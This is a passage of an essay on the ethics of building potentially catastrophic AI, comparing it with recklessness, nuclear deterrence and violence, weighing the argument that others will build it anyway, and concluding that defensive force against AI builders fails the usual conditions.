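Employing hundreds of people to reduce the risk would probably not be enough to show that an AI company does not "disregard" it. Someone who drives at twice the speed limit is still taking a risk, even if they watch the road very carefully. Good precautions help the company mainly by making the risk smaller and its conduct more reasonable.

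The catastrophe laws also fit AI less well than they fit viruses. A judge might read "any other means" as limited to things like fire and poison gas. The Maine Legislature's *Causing a catastrophe* names bacteria and viruses, which removes this doubt for laboratories, but the offence applies only if a catastrophe happens.

The most difficult part of the definition is the word "unjustifiable." A surgeon may take a substantial risk with a patient's life without being reckless, because the operation justifies the risk. Builders are likewise reckless only if the benefits of their technology fail to justify its risk, so calling them reckless assumes this and can't prove it. Robinson argues in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that American criminal law defines when a person's attitude to a risk deserves punishment but not which risks are forbidden. A builder could not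 learn from the Code, for example, whether a 1% chance of extinction is allowed.

The Code has a "choice of evils" defence for people who break the law to avoid something worse. But they cannot use it against a charge of recklessness if they were reckless in judging that the act was necessary. To rely on the defence against such a charge, a builder who claims that only superintelligence can save humanity would need to have examined that claim with some care.

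### Threats, bluffs and accidents

The roulette player and the waste dumpers created danger without intending the harm. Nuclear deterrence creates danger too, but it also involves a threat to kill. A state announces that it will destroy its enemy's cities if attacked, though it hopes never to do so. Cold War critics of deterrence disagreed about whether it was wrong because of the intention behind the threat or because of the danger.

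The Methodist theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to a scheme for preventing road accidents by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Everyone drives carefully, and no one dies on the roads. Ramsey thought the scheme would be wrong even if it worked perfectly, because it uses innocent lives merely as a means of restraining drivers. He still accepted some forms of deterrence. He thought a state could threaten military targets, and that the prospect of unavoidable civilian deaths nearby might be enough to deter the enemy.

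Walzer found Ramsey's image of babies tied to car bumpers misleading. Such a baby is a captive, whereas people who live under a nuclear threat go to work and bring up their families much as they did before. This difference makes deterrence less cruel than Ramsey's scheme, but it doesn't answer the complaint that deterrence works by endangering innocent people. That complaint doesn't apply to AI companies, because they would sell at least as many subscriptions if their models were perfectly safe.

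In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagined a state that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill a great many innocent people and achieve nothing. But forming the intention will very probably prevent the attack, and then nobody will retaliate. Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend something it would be wrong to do. He also noted that a thoroughly good leader might be unable to form the intention, and might have to become a worse person to protect the country.

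Kavka's leader has a murderous intention that will probably save lives, whereas the builder means well but may kill people. Anyone who excuses the builder only for meaning well should therefore be ready to condemn the leader, however many lives the threat saves.

Jeff McMahan criticised the intention-based case against deterrence in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985). He thought it implausible that a conditional intention, which its holders would probably never act on, must decide the matter if giving up the weapons would expose more innocent people to attack. The example of a president who is secretly bluffing shows another weakness. She has resolved never to retaliate, so she doesn't intend to kill anyone, but her submarines still patrol, their crews still train to fire, and the other side still keeps its missiles ready because of hers.

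In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The danger would have been just as great if the American president had never intended to carry out his nuclear threats.

In *Immoral Risks* (1985), Douglas Lackey argued that nuclear deterrence wrongs innocent people by imposing a risk of death on them, whatever anyone intends. Some of them live in countries that have no part in the conflict but would suffer from fallout or famine after a war. A president who is only bluffing about retaliation still exposes these people to the risk of an accident.

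| Case | Endangers people as a means | Conditional intention to kill | Risk to innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere nuclear threat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret bluff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Virus laboratory or AI company | No | No | Yes |

Of these objections, only Lackey's still applies when the builder threatens nobody. A government that wanted superintelligence to intimidate its enemies would face the others too. His objection supports the comparison with violence in one way, because it shows that a serious objection to nuclear policy need not depend on anyone's wish to kill. But without a threat, the comparison loses what made Ramsey's scheme look so much like an attack. A defender of deterrence can also answer Lackey by arguing that the weapons prevent a war that would kill far more people, so his objection is open to the same dispute about benefits as the charge of recklessness.

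### What people at AI companies say they believe

Recklessness in law depends heavily on what the builder was aware of. Several people in the AI industry have been unusually frank about the risks they see. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an Axios event in Washington that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could include disasters much smaller than extinction. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", while urging people to face the risks without illusions.

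When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he claimed in a post that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduces much of the post.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed him publicly. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits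 as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reports.

The 10% figure is Hubinger's, although the summary of The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic. The distinction is important because people at the same company may hold very different beliefs, and the beliefs of those who decide whether to go ahead matter more than those of a researcher who can't stop the project. Amodei, who is one of those who decide, said of Coxon on CNN that weekend, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans*. He also said that Coxon had been criticising the industry's speed, not Anthropic. That is a generous interpretation of Coxon's post, which reads, of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

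Amodei no longer wants to give a single percentage, because he thinks it makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice". He thinks the chance of disaster is very low if the industry takes the right path and could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one. He has a point, because AI companies can still change course, whereas Malone could not influence where the bullet was once he had started pulling the trigger. But the people at risk face both possibilities. If the chance of disaster were 2% on the right path and 30% on the wrong one, and the two paths were equally likely, the overall chance would be 16%.

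None of these people says that today's models are likely to kill everyone. Hubinger calls the risk from present models "low", and Coxon told CNN that "Right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. They fear a future superintelligence, especially one that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. So the charge that builders knowingly gamble with everyone's life applies better to the pursuit of superintelligence than to any product now on sale. Similarly, Malone could still have taken the bullet out in the minutes between loading his gun and putting it against Long's side.

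Some outsiders doubt that the fear is sincere. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Coxon, who had already given up his job, denied that it was a marketing stunt. If an executive exaggerated the danger to impress investors, that would be dishonest, but it would not make the executive knowingly reckless, because that charge depends on what the executive believes, and public statements are only evidence of belief.

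### A builder who sees no danger

One forum writer argues that a constraint against helping to cause a catastrophe binds only people who believe their work is likely to cause one. Suppose an engineer joins an AI company because she sincerely thinks its models are harmless. A critic who thinks the models will kill everyone can say she has made a terrible factual mistake, but the writer thinks it is unfair to accuse her of breaking a moral rule on the basis of the critic's beliefs rather than her own. The writer adds that if only the actual risk counted, these constraints would be no different from judgements about consequences.

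The constraint applies to her if she believes the facts that make her work wrong, even if she does not believe that it is wrong. A hired killer who sees nothing wrong with murder still knows that he is killing people. The Model Penal Code makes much the same distinction. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the person was not reckless, but ignorance of the law is generally no defence.

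On this view the engineer is at most negligent. In the Code's terms, she may have failed to notice a risk she should have noticed. If people died as a result, the crime could be negligent homicide, which is less serious than manslaughter or murder. If nobody died, she would have committed neither of the Code's pure-risk offences, endangerment and risking a catastrophe, because both require recklessness.

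The standard reply is that ignorance can itself be blameworthy. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about its safety, but an inspection would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and trusts that Providence will protect the families on board, until he sincerely believes that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

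The Code makes a limited exception along these lines. If a person chooses to get drunk and fails to notice a risk they would have noticed sober, their unawareness is no excuse. No similar provision exists for a person whose unawareness comes from ambition or the prospect of a large payout, though either can surely affect judgement.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen argues in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance results from an earlier choice they knew was wrong. Clifford's shipowner may be to blame by this standard, since he began with doubts and chose to suppress them. But Rosen's view may excuse an engineer who has spent her whole career among optimists and has never heard a serious argument that the technology is dangerous.

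An informed sceptic such as Yann LeCun is a different case. He has heard the arguments that AI could cause human extinction many times and has given reasons for rejecting them. He may be mistaken, but he has not avoided the subject. Someone who runs a leading AI company and has never looked into the danger is harder to excuse, because the industry's own senior staff now warn about it. Clifford's shipowner would not pay for an inspection, and a useful test of builders is whether they would pay for an investigation that might produce an unwelcome answer.

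### Whether candour makes a builder worse

If awareness of a risk makes an act reckless, a builder who admits the risk seems to be in a worse position than one who dismisses it. Coxon wrote in his post that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". On a strictly belief-relative view, Anthropic's staff would be breaking a constraint that many of OpenAI's staff were not, even if the two companies built identical systems. Current Affairs used the headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* to make the charge against builders who admit the risk.

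This is partly right, because a person who believes there is a 10% chance of killing everyone and goes ahead can't plead ignorance. But it would be strange if a builder could make the project permissible by thinking about it less. Derek Parfit distinguished between what is wrong given the facts, the available evidence, and the person's beliefs. If the evidence supports a serious risk, then both the builder who believes in the risk and the one who dismisses it ought to stop. The second may have an excuse for failing to see the risk, but it is a poor one if he talked himself out of his doubts, like a shipowner who persuades himself that an unsound ship is safe.

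An executive who privately fears the danger but appears calm in public has the same guilty knowledge as Hubinger, and is also misleading people. Amodei seems to think this has been common, since CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. If critics treated every frank statement as a confession and every reassuring one as a sign of innocence, executives would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the public would find it harder to learn about the risk, let alone refuse it.

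A candid builder therefore deserves some credit for the warning, but giving a warning does not entitle the builder to go ahead. If the taxi driver announced the 1% risk and then drove at the gap, he would still owe his passengers a reason. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic say they go ahead because "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

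## Firm rules, and the reply that others will build it anyway

A hired killer could similarly argue that if he turns down a contract, the client will hire someone crueller, so the victim is better off with him. Hardly anyone would accept this, because the rule against murder makes no exception for killers who are better than the alternative. Whether an AI company can use the argument depends on whether a rule against building dangerous technology would be just as firm. That depends on why the rule against violence is firm.

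### Why the rule against violence is firm

Many people who generally judge actions by their results still think it would be disastrous to decide case by case whether violence would do more good than harm. Yudkowsky's explanation, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), is that humans run on "corrupted hardware". Some of our ancestors sincerely believed they would rule better than the corrupt leaders they overthrew, then became corrupt themselves and left more descendants as a result. So a person's feeling that seizing power would be good for everyone is poor evidence that it would be.

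His remedy is the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He avoids the wording "even when murder *seems* good for the tribe" because a would-be murderer could answer that in his case the benefit is real.

Yudkowsky then takes up the philosopher's case in which pushing one person in front of a train is certain to save five. He thinks it is a dodge to refuse to answer on the ground that no human can be that certain, because people already accept that every legal system will jail some innocent people in order to jail the guilty. He keeps the rule for humans but doesn't think it is right in itself. Creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm their own gains did to others, would need a rule telling them to help themselves, or they would stop breathing for fear of using someone else's oxygen.

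This reason seems to apply very well to builders. A founder who concludes that the world will be safest if he builds superintelligence has also concluded that he should become rich and powerful. But Yudkowsky justifies his rule partly by the historical record, and people who murdered for the common good have a much worse record than people who built machines for it. A builder can also correct the bias Yudkowsky describes by handing the decision to outsiders who own no shares, and a regulator can insist on this. So this reason more clearly supports a rule against builders judging their own risks than a rule against building.

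Exceptions also invite imitation, because anyone who believes he is in the same position can use the same excuse. As *What Deontological Bars?* points out, every leader has policies that some gun owner thinks are terrible. If that were a good enough reason to shoot, leaders would face constant attempts on their lives, and the country would either fall apart or become a security state.

Something like this has already happened in AI. OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 that Google would control the technology. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly over safety, and Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, later started xAI and presented it as a safer alternative. Each new company could claim to be more responsible than existing ones, but each also gave the others another rival to worry about. Imitation may be a greater danger here than with assassination, because founders can expect investment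 and don't face the prison sentence an assassin would.

The third reason is that everyone gains from a rule that all can rely on. A person who gives up violence usually loses very little and can walk down the street unarmed. Giving up a technology that might cure diseases would mean a greater loss, so the bargain is less obviously good. Someone who refrains from murder is also keeping a rule that nearly everybody else already keeps, whereas a builder who stops today can't rely on rivals to stop too. The gains from a reliable rule are a strong reason to create one for all builders, but they are much less help in deciding what one builder should do before it exists.

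Until then, one company's restraint can still lower the risk, even though a single careless rival is enough to kill everyone. Suppose five companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing extinction. Their combined risk is about 18.5%, and if one of them stops, it falls to about 15.1%. The company that stops removes roughly its own share of the risk, provided that the others don't hire its engineers and take over its customers.

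### Armies, camp guards and AI companies

Alexander tries to work out when a rule still binds people if others are breaking it. The question comes from a dispute among people who fear AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible company win the race, while others want to pause or ban the research. Some of the second group suspect that supporting any of these companies crosses a moral line, even a company whose product has an 80% chance of ending the world when its rival's has a 90% chance. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become a concentration camp guard if they could get away with being 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would reduce the brutality, but most people would presumably hesitate.

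He begins with the familiar idea that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow. This rules out assassination. It also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army, because there would be no wars if every country did that. But it would be a catastrophe if only Ukraine did it.

Alexander's next candidate is a rule that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because other countries have armies. But it is hard to tell when a norm has stopped working, and some people are eager to announce that it has. Alexander does not think the recent attempts on Donald Trump's life permit Republicans to retaliate in kind, and he would say the same if one had succeeded. The rule is also too permissive, because so many people exaggerate online that it would allow him to mislead his readers for the sake of a good charity.

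Alexander's best attempt at a rule forbids anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless other people are breaking the rule and anyone who keeps it will lose to them as a result. Ukraine qualifies for this exception, but a blogger doesn't, because he can survive other bloggers' falsehoods. Alexander is still uneasy about what counts as losing. If honesty lost him 10% of his subscribers, he thinks he would have to stay honest, but he can't name a percentage at which that would change.

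The table shows what each test seems to imply, on the assumption that AI companies' work really is dangerous.

| Test | Ukraine keeps its army | Blogger misleads readers for charity | Man becomes a less brutal camp guard | Supporter helps the least irresponsible AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do only what everyone could do | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do not be first to break a working norm | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
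| Do nothing that would be bad if universal, unless keeping the rule means losing to those who break it | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, if read strictly | Unclear |

Alexander is more lenient about the last two cases. He thinks the norm against supporting AI companies is thoroughly broken, since the companies already have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars. But he notices that the same reasoning would justify taking the guard's job. He thinks that to refuse the job, a person would have to act as if everyone else would refuse too, which brings back the problem of the army.

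His own third test seems to offer a way out. The exception that covers Ukraine applies because an army protects the country that keeps it. A man who turns down the guard's job loses a wage, but taking it and beating prisoners a little less hard wouldn't protect him from anyone, so he can't use that exception.

An AI company's case falls somewhere between the drug dealer's and Ukraine's. The prospect of losing customers can't excuse the company, because a drug dealer could say the same. A company that expects a careless rival to kill everyone, including its own staff, has much more to lose, but building its own AI does not obviously prevent those deaths. A second AI protects people only if it displaces the dangerous one, helps to defend against it, or gives the company enough influence to make rivals more careful. The company may be right that its AI would do one of these, but it has to show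 this. Ukraine has much less to prove, because everybody knows that a country that can't resist an invasion gets occupied.

Another, simpler solution to the army case is to put the condition into the rule. A country could keep an army only while its neighbours have them, never attack first, and keep offering to disarm together. All countries could follow that rule at the same time, with good results. The equivalent for a company would be to build the technology only while others do, campaign openly for a halt that binds everyone including itself, and stop when the halt comes. A company that fought every proposal for such a halt would break this rule, however good its intentions and however careful its engineers.

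### Whether "don't build a doomsday machine" is as plain as "don't murder"

A long argument from 2025 in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, covers many of the same points. Samin, a critic of the AI companies, had written that nobody at Anthropic could point to a credible plan for controlling a model smarter than people, and that professional ethics in any other dangerous field would forbid releasing such technology. Most of the argument that followed was between Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, and a commenter called Neel, apparently Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

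Pace thought it wrong to race towards something that could well cause extinction, even if a calculation favoured doing so. He imagined an assassin about to kill two people who offers to spare one if you kill the other. Pace held that anyone who accepts saves a life but should still face a murder charge. Nanda answered that he judged acts by their consequences, especially when the stakes were this high, and strongly favoured any action that made extinction less likely.

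Pace said that he too judged by consequences in the end. He argued that people who can't foresee all the effects of their actions do better if they refuse to cross certain lines. If a civilisation raced to destroy itself, he thought the natural place to have drawn the line, in hindsight, would be at building the machine and competing to be first.

Nanda thought this only moved the disagreement from whether an act has good consequences to whether a rule does. He is right that the disagreement remains, but the evidence is different. People can look at how a rule has worked for thousands of others, while one founder's forecast about his own company has no such record.

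Nanda then argued that the two rules have different foundations. Nearly everyone accepts the rule against murder, so a murderer damages a social contract that protects us all. He saw no such contract about AI, and he doubted that other companies would slow down if Anthropic stopped. Pace disputed that prediction. He could not remember anyone closing a multi-billion-dollar business on ethical grounds, let alone for fear of extinction, and he expected the shock to make the public and employees of the other companies take the danger far more seriously. He also denied that people must wait for society to agree before they draw a moral line, since going along with Nazism was wrong even though the government endorsed it.

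The example of Nazism shows that an act can be terribly wrong without any shared agreement against it. It is weaker evidence that a rule against building such technologies should be as firm as the rule against murder, which is firm partly because everyone relies on it.

Nanda's next point, probably his best, is that if you don't murder someone, that person lives, but if you don't build the AI, somebody else may build it and everyone dies anyway. Pace replied that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. He compared AI companies that call the technology inevitable to a general who will never take responsibility for starting a war, because he says that war is inevitable and the only question is how quickly it ends.

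Whether the Bob example works depends on whether the second killer joins the first or replaces him, which Pace leaves open. Suppose the first killer has a 20% chance of killing Bob. If the second joins in with a separate 15% chance, Bob's risk rises to 32%. If the second replaces the first, the risk falls to 15%, and Bob might well be glad. The second killer would still be a would-be murderer if he really tried to kill Bob, but a builder is not trying to kill anyone. So the most important question about a careful AI company is whether it replaces a careless one or just adds another company to the race.

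Nanda also compared a careful company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. He argued that Pace had plausibly sped up AI too, by helping to run a forum that made its danger better known, so Pace's work differed from Anthropic's only in scale. Pace replied that a surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent. He added that "don't commit murder" and "don't build a doomsday machine" are simple, natural rules, while nobody would think of a rule against running a forum with high standards of argument.

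Pace's rule is simple to state but much harder to apply than the rule against murder. A man with a knife at someone's throat knows what he is about to do. An AI company decides only to train a somewhat larger model, and staff who see no danger in that would say the rule doesn't apply to them. A ban on training runs above a certain size, which Pace mentions as something governments could agree on, would be much easier to apply. But that clarity would come from the ban rather than from Pace's rule, and somebody would still have to choose the size.

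They also disagreed about joining a bad movement to improve it. Pace compared the AI companies to two political factions whose supporters want to commit genocide against their neighbours. He thought it would still be wrong to found a third genocidal faction with wiser leaders, and that even a mid-level official who only did paperwork would share the blame if his faction carried out a genocide. Nanda was comfortable with founding the third faction if it made genocide less likely. People might accept this from a leader who joined to restrain the killers, but much less readily from one who had to stir up hatred himself to keep his followers. An AI company that must match its rivals' most powerful models to have any influence is in a position like the second leader's.

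Nanda also doubted that ordinary morality was a good guide, since it had developed without doomsday machines. He pointed out that mass vaccination against Covid might have helped resistant strains to spread, especially where governments delayed second doses to give more people a first one, and he thought the benefits clearly outweighed that risk. Pace replied that people regularly find moral lines in new situations, and gave the example that everyone can see it is wrong to pose as several people in an argument on an internet forum, even though forums are new. The novelty of AI seems to weaken both positions about equally, because forecasts about a situation that nobody has faced might fail just as old rules might.

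Near the end, Pace described two projects that he might regard as "only morally murky". In one, the builders would tell the public loudly that they were building a possible doomsday machine, and would lobby hard for the government to shut down the whole industry, including them. In the other, the builders would never develop or release leading models and would use their work to warn people. Nanda concluded that they were now haggling over how good a builder's reasons had to be. Another commenter replied that a builder who begs society to stop it is doing something closer to asking for consent than to offering a good reason. Nanda found this reasonable, and said he would happily hold Anthropic to the standard of doing what would leave us much better off if everyone did it. In a further reply, someone complained that Nanda had still missed the point, which was that people should distrust their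 own calculations when these favor crossing a moral line.

They were closer to agreeing than either seemed to notice, because a company that builds while campaigning to be stopped follows much the same conditional rule as a country that keeps an army while offering to disarm. Nanda also conceded that a builder would be highly reckless if it were the only one able to cause extinction and could stop, so his whole defence depends on there being other builders.

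### Work that someone else would do

Bernard Williams discussed the same defence in a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being. In his example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his family is suffering because his wife has to support them. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more eagerly.

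A utilitarian should apparently tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought many people would wonder whether this could be right. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and a theory that treats George as just another way to slow the laboratory down leaves no room for his deepest commitments.

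George's case is easier to defend than a careful AI company's. There is one job, so by taking it he keeps the eager chemist out, and he helps by working slowly. A new AI company adds another competitor instead of filling a vacancy that a worse company would have filled, and it can't work slowly if its influence depends on keeping up. An engineer who applies for an existing job at such a company is much more like George.

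The claim that an engineer's work makes no difference can mean two things. One is that her contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover attacked this idea in a 1975 paper with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. At first each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Some later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

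It is also easy to wrongly dismiss a tiny share of an enormous risk. If 5,000 employees together add 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction, an equal share for each is one in 100,000. With eight billion people at risk, that share amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

The other thought is that somebody else will do the work, and the example of the bandits does not help answer it. If the next candidate would contribute 98% as much as this engineer, her refusal prevents 1,600 expected deaths rather than 80,000. That is still a shocking number to weigh against a salary. The estimate holds only if her work would do nothing to reduce the danger. If she would have found faults that her replacement would miss, her refusal might increase expected deaths.

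Glover took this second thought more seriously than the first. But a person can seldom be sure that someone else will do the work, or do it as well. A commenter in Samin's thread had given up ordinary AI research for safety work about ten years earlier, and could not tell whether this had slowed anything. He had thought of several good ideas years before others published them, but might never have made them work. According to another comment, a few unusual people made most of the breakthroughs, often in directions that were unpopular at the time. Its example was Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If that is right, the most talented researchers are the least justified in saying that someone else would do the work.

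### Which alternative is available

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone if only careless companies build it. If a careful company joins them, the others adopt some of its precautions and the chance falls to 15%. If every company stops, the chance falls to 5% rather than zero, because someone may still build the AI in secret.

| Choice | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
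| Only careless companies build | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| A careful company joins them | 15% | 1.2 billion |
| All companies stop | 5% | 400 million |

If the careful company can only choose between joining the race and staying out, joining prevents 400 million expected deaths. But the race it has joined causes 800 million more expected deaths than a general halt would. Both comparisons are correct, so the company's defenders and critics can agree on every figure in the table and still reach opposite verdicts.

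The options depend on who is choosing. A single engineer or company can't bring about a general halt. The governments of the countries where the companies operate probably could, so they can't excuse a 15% risk by saying it is less than 20%. If a company tells governments that a halt is impossible, and then cites the lack of a halt as its reason to build, it is using a situation it helped create as an excuse.

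Usually a halt is neither certain nor impossible. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company's refusal brings one about, perhaps by alarming the public in the way Pace expected. If joining rules out a halt, refusing is safer whenever

5% × *q* + 20% × (1 − *q*) < 15%,

which is true if *q* is more than one in three. If there is a 10% chance of a halt even after the company joins, *q* would have to be over 40%. One company's refusal seems unlikely to have so large an effect.

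The careful company may also have more influence from inside the race. If it had a 30% chance of securing a halt by joining and a 10% chance by refusing, the overall risk would be 12% if it joined and 18.5% if it refused. But these figures hold only if its joining doesn't make the careless companies hurry. If it pushed the 15% up to 21%, joining would be worse than staying out, even with no hope of a halt.

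A commenter in Samin's thread made a similar argument with different numbers. Someone at Anthropic might think there is a 15% chance of doom if Anthropic builds human-level AI and a 30% chance if another company does. Someone objected in reply that Anthropic also has to get there first, and that the others then have to stop. If Anthropic had a one in three chance of being first, and everyone else then stopped, the overall risk would be 25%. But if Anthropic succeeded safely and a careless company still built its own AI, humanity would have faced both risks. Unless the first AI gave some protection against the second, the total risk would be 40.5%, higher than the 30% if Anthropic had never existed.

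What makes a company careful also matters. A commenter on *Debate*, a forum discussion of whether it is ethical to work at AI companies, sees "a world of difference" in a team that can explain mechanistically how it will prevent a doomsday device from killing people. A company that is more worried than its rivals but has no such explanation may not lower the risk by 5 percentage points, or at all.

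Defenders of a constraint might say that these numbers don't matter, because the careful company would be endangering people itself, and what others do is their own responsibility. That seems right in Transplant, where the surgeon would be sacrificing one person for the sake of others. But extinction threatens the same eight billion people whoever causes it. If a halt is impossible, the careful company lowers the risk to all of them, and it is hard to say on whose behalf it would be refusing. People might still want a say, but most would surely choose a 15% risk over a 20% one. This is the strongest argument for the careful builder, and it has no equivalent in most cases of violence.

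The reply that others will build the technology anyway is only as strong as the claims that a halt is impossible and that joining lowers the risk, and both claims usually come from people who want to build. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than 5 percentage points, so nobody can check whether a company has lowered the risk by so small an amount. In circumstances like these, Yudkowsky thinks people should distrust a conclusion that benefits them.

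The public may not be impressed either. Someone in Samin's thread predicted worldwide riots if people understood what the companies were doing, and someone else pointed out that nobody rioted against the makers of nuclear weapons. The first commenter doubted that hearing "our relative contribution to the omnicide was low" would calm people. That sounds right about angry people, although they would have less reason to be angry with a company that really had made them safer.

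Several companies together may also be able to achieve a halt that none could achieve alone. One participant in the thread guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, human-level AI might be delayed by five to ten years, because most other developers were following their lead. That guess is from 2025 and may be too optimistic now that more companies are close behind. But if it was roughly right, each of the three could truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, even though together they were rejecting the safest option in the table. A company in that position can show good faith without stopping alone, by publicly promising to stop if the other two do and letting outsiders check that it keeps its promise.

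## What responses the comparison would justify

If building a dangerous technology is comparable to violence, it might seem that people may stop a builder just as they may stop an attacker. Opponents of the comparison turn this into an argument from absurdity:

1. If building were comparable to violence, force against builders would be legitimate defence.
2. Force against builders is not legitimate defence.
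3. So building is not comparable to violence.

The conclusion follows from lines 1 and 2, and nearly everyone in the dispute accepts line 2. Anyone who wants to keep the comparison therefore has to show that line 1 is false.

Cruder versions are common online. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects several in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). In these, people claim that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would turn to violence, so those who expect it and still condemn violence must be cowards or liars. Others seem to infer that AI can't be so dangerous, because believing it is might lead someone to violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky mocks this inference as an appeal to consequences. Whether a superintelligence could kill everyone depends on facts about machines, not on how people might react to those facts.

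But Yudkowsky's reply fails to defend the comparison, because the comparison is a moral claim, and we can reasonably reject a moral claim for implying something monstrous.

A better reply is that the same argument would justify attacking people who delay AI. Mowshowitz notes that some AI enthusiasts call anyone who delays it a murderer, because it might cure diseases. Bostrom's case for launching early also depends on the huge number of people who would die during a delay. If causing deaths on that scale always made a person a legitimate target, regulators who delay a cure would be legitimate targets too. Hardly anyone would accept that, though delay could still cause deaths, and causing it could still be a serious wrong.

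### When people may use force in defence

Most philosophers apply four conditions to defensive force, though they disagree about the details. Suppose Bill is holding a revolver to the head of Joe, who is asleep. Knocking Bill down meets all four conditions. Bill is liable to force because he has lost his right not to be knocked down by threatening Joe. The force is necessary if nothing milder would stop him. It is proportionate because a bruise for Bill is a small harm compared with the danger to Joe. It also has a reasonable prospect of success, since Bill can't easily shoot Joe from the floor.

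Liability is the condition philosophers dispute most. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the driver is liable to defensive force because he chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a small risk. Many people find this harsh. A builder who knowingly takes a serious risk has less of an excuse than the driver, but the driver becomes liable only when his car is heading for someone. His plan to drive to work doesn't permit anyone to attack him at home the night before. Even Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over the danger, says there is no risk of extinction right now. A person can also be liable to something other than violence, as a speeding driver is liable to a fine.

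The necessity condition rules out force while milder means remain. Opponents of the ferret experiments spent about fifteen years publishing estimates, answering their critics and lobbying officials, and in 2026 the American government stopped funding such work. Campaigners may not have fifteen years to deal with AI, but they can still use elections, lawsuits and legislation. To show that force was necessary, a person would have to show that these methods had no real chance of working and that force did have a real chance.

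Proportionality compares the harm that force does with the harm it would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the target threatens. If a burglar has already passed the jewels to a friend who has driven away, breaking his arm won't recover them. An attack is therefore not proportionate just because eight billion lives are at stake. Even a one in a million chance of preventing extinction would save 8,000 lives in expectation, but that calculation leaves out the chance that an attack makes extinction more likely, which could be just as large. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum essay, predicts that frightened companies would cancel outside audits and hurry, and that governments would refuse to meet anyone associated with the cause. The rule against violence is also meant to restrain overconfident forecasters, and anyone who concludes from such a calculation that he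 should attack is one of them.

Yudkowsky stresses the last condition. He argues that AI research doesn't depend on any one person or company. If the head of a leading laboratory decided to shut it down, the owners would replace him, and if the owners shut it down themselves, the researchers would move elsewhere. He thinks stopping 5% of the research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity.

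A wrong can be very serious without meeting these conditions. The table compares Bill with a retired war criminal in a care home, an official who steals a hospital's medicine fund, and an AI company.

| Case | Grave wrong | Private force necessary | Private force would avert the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
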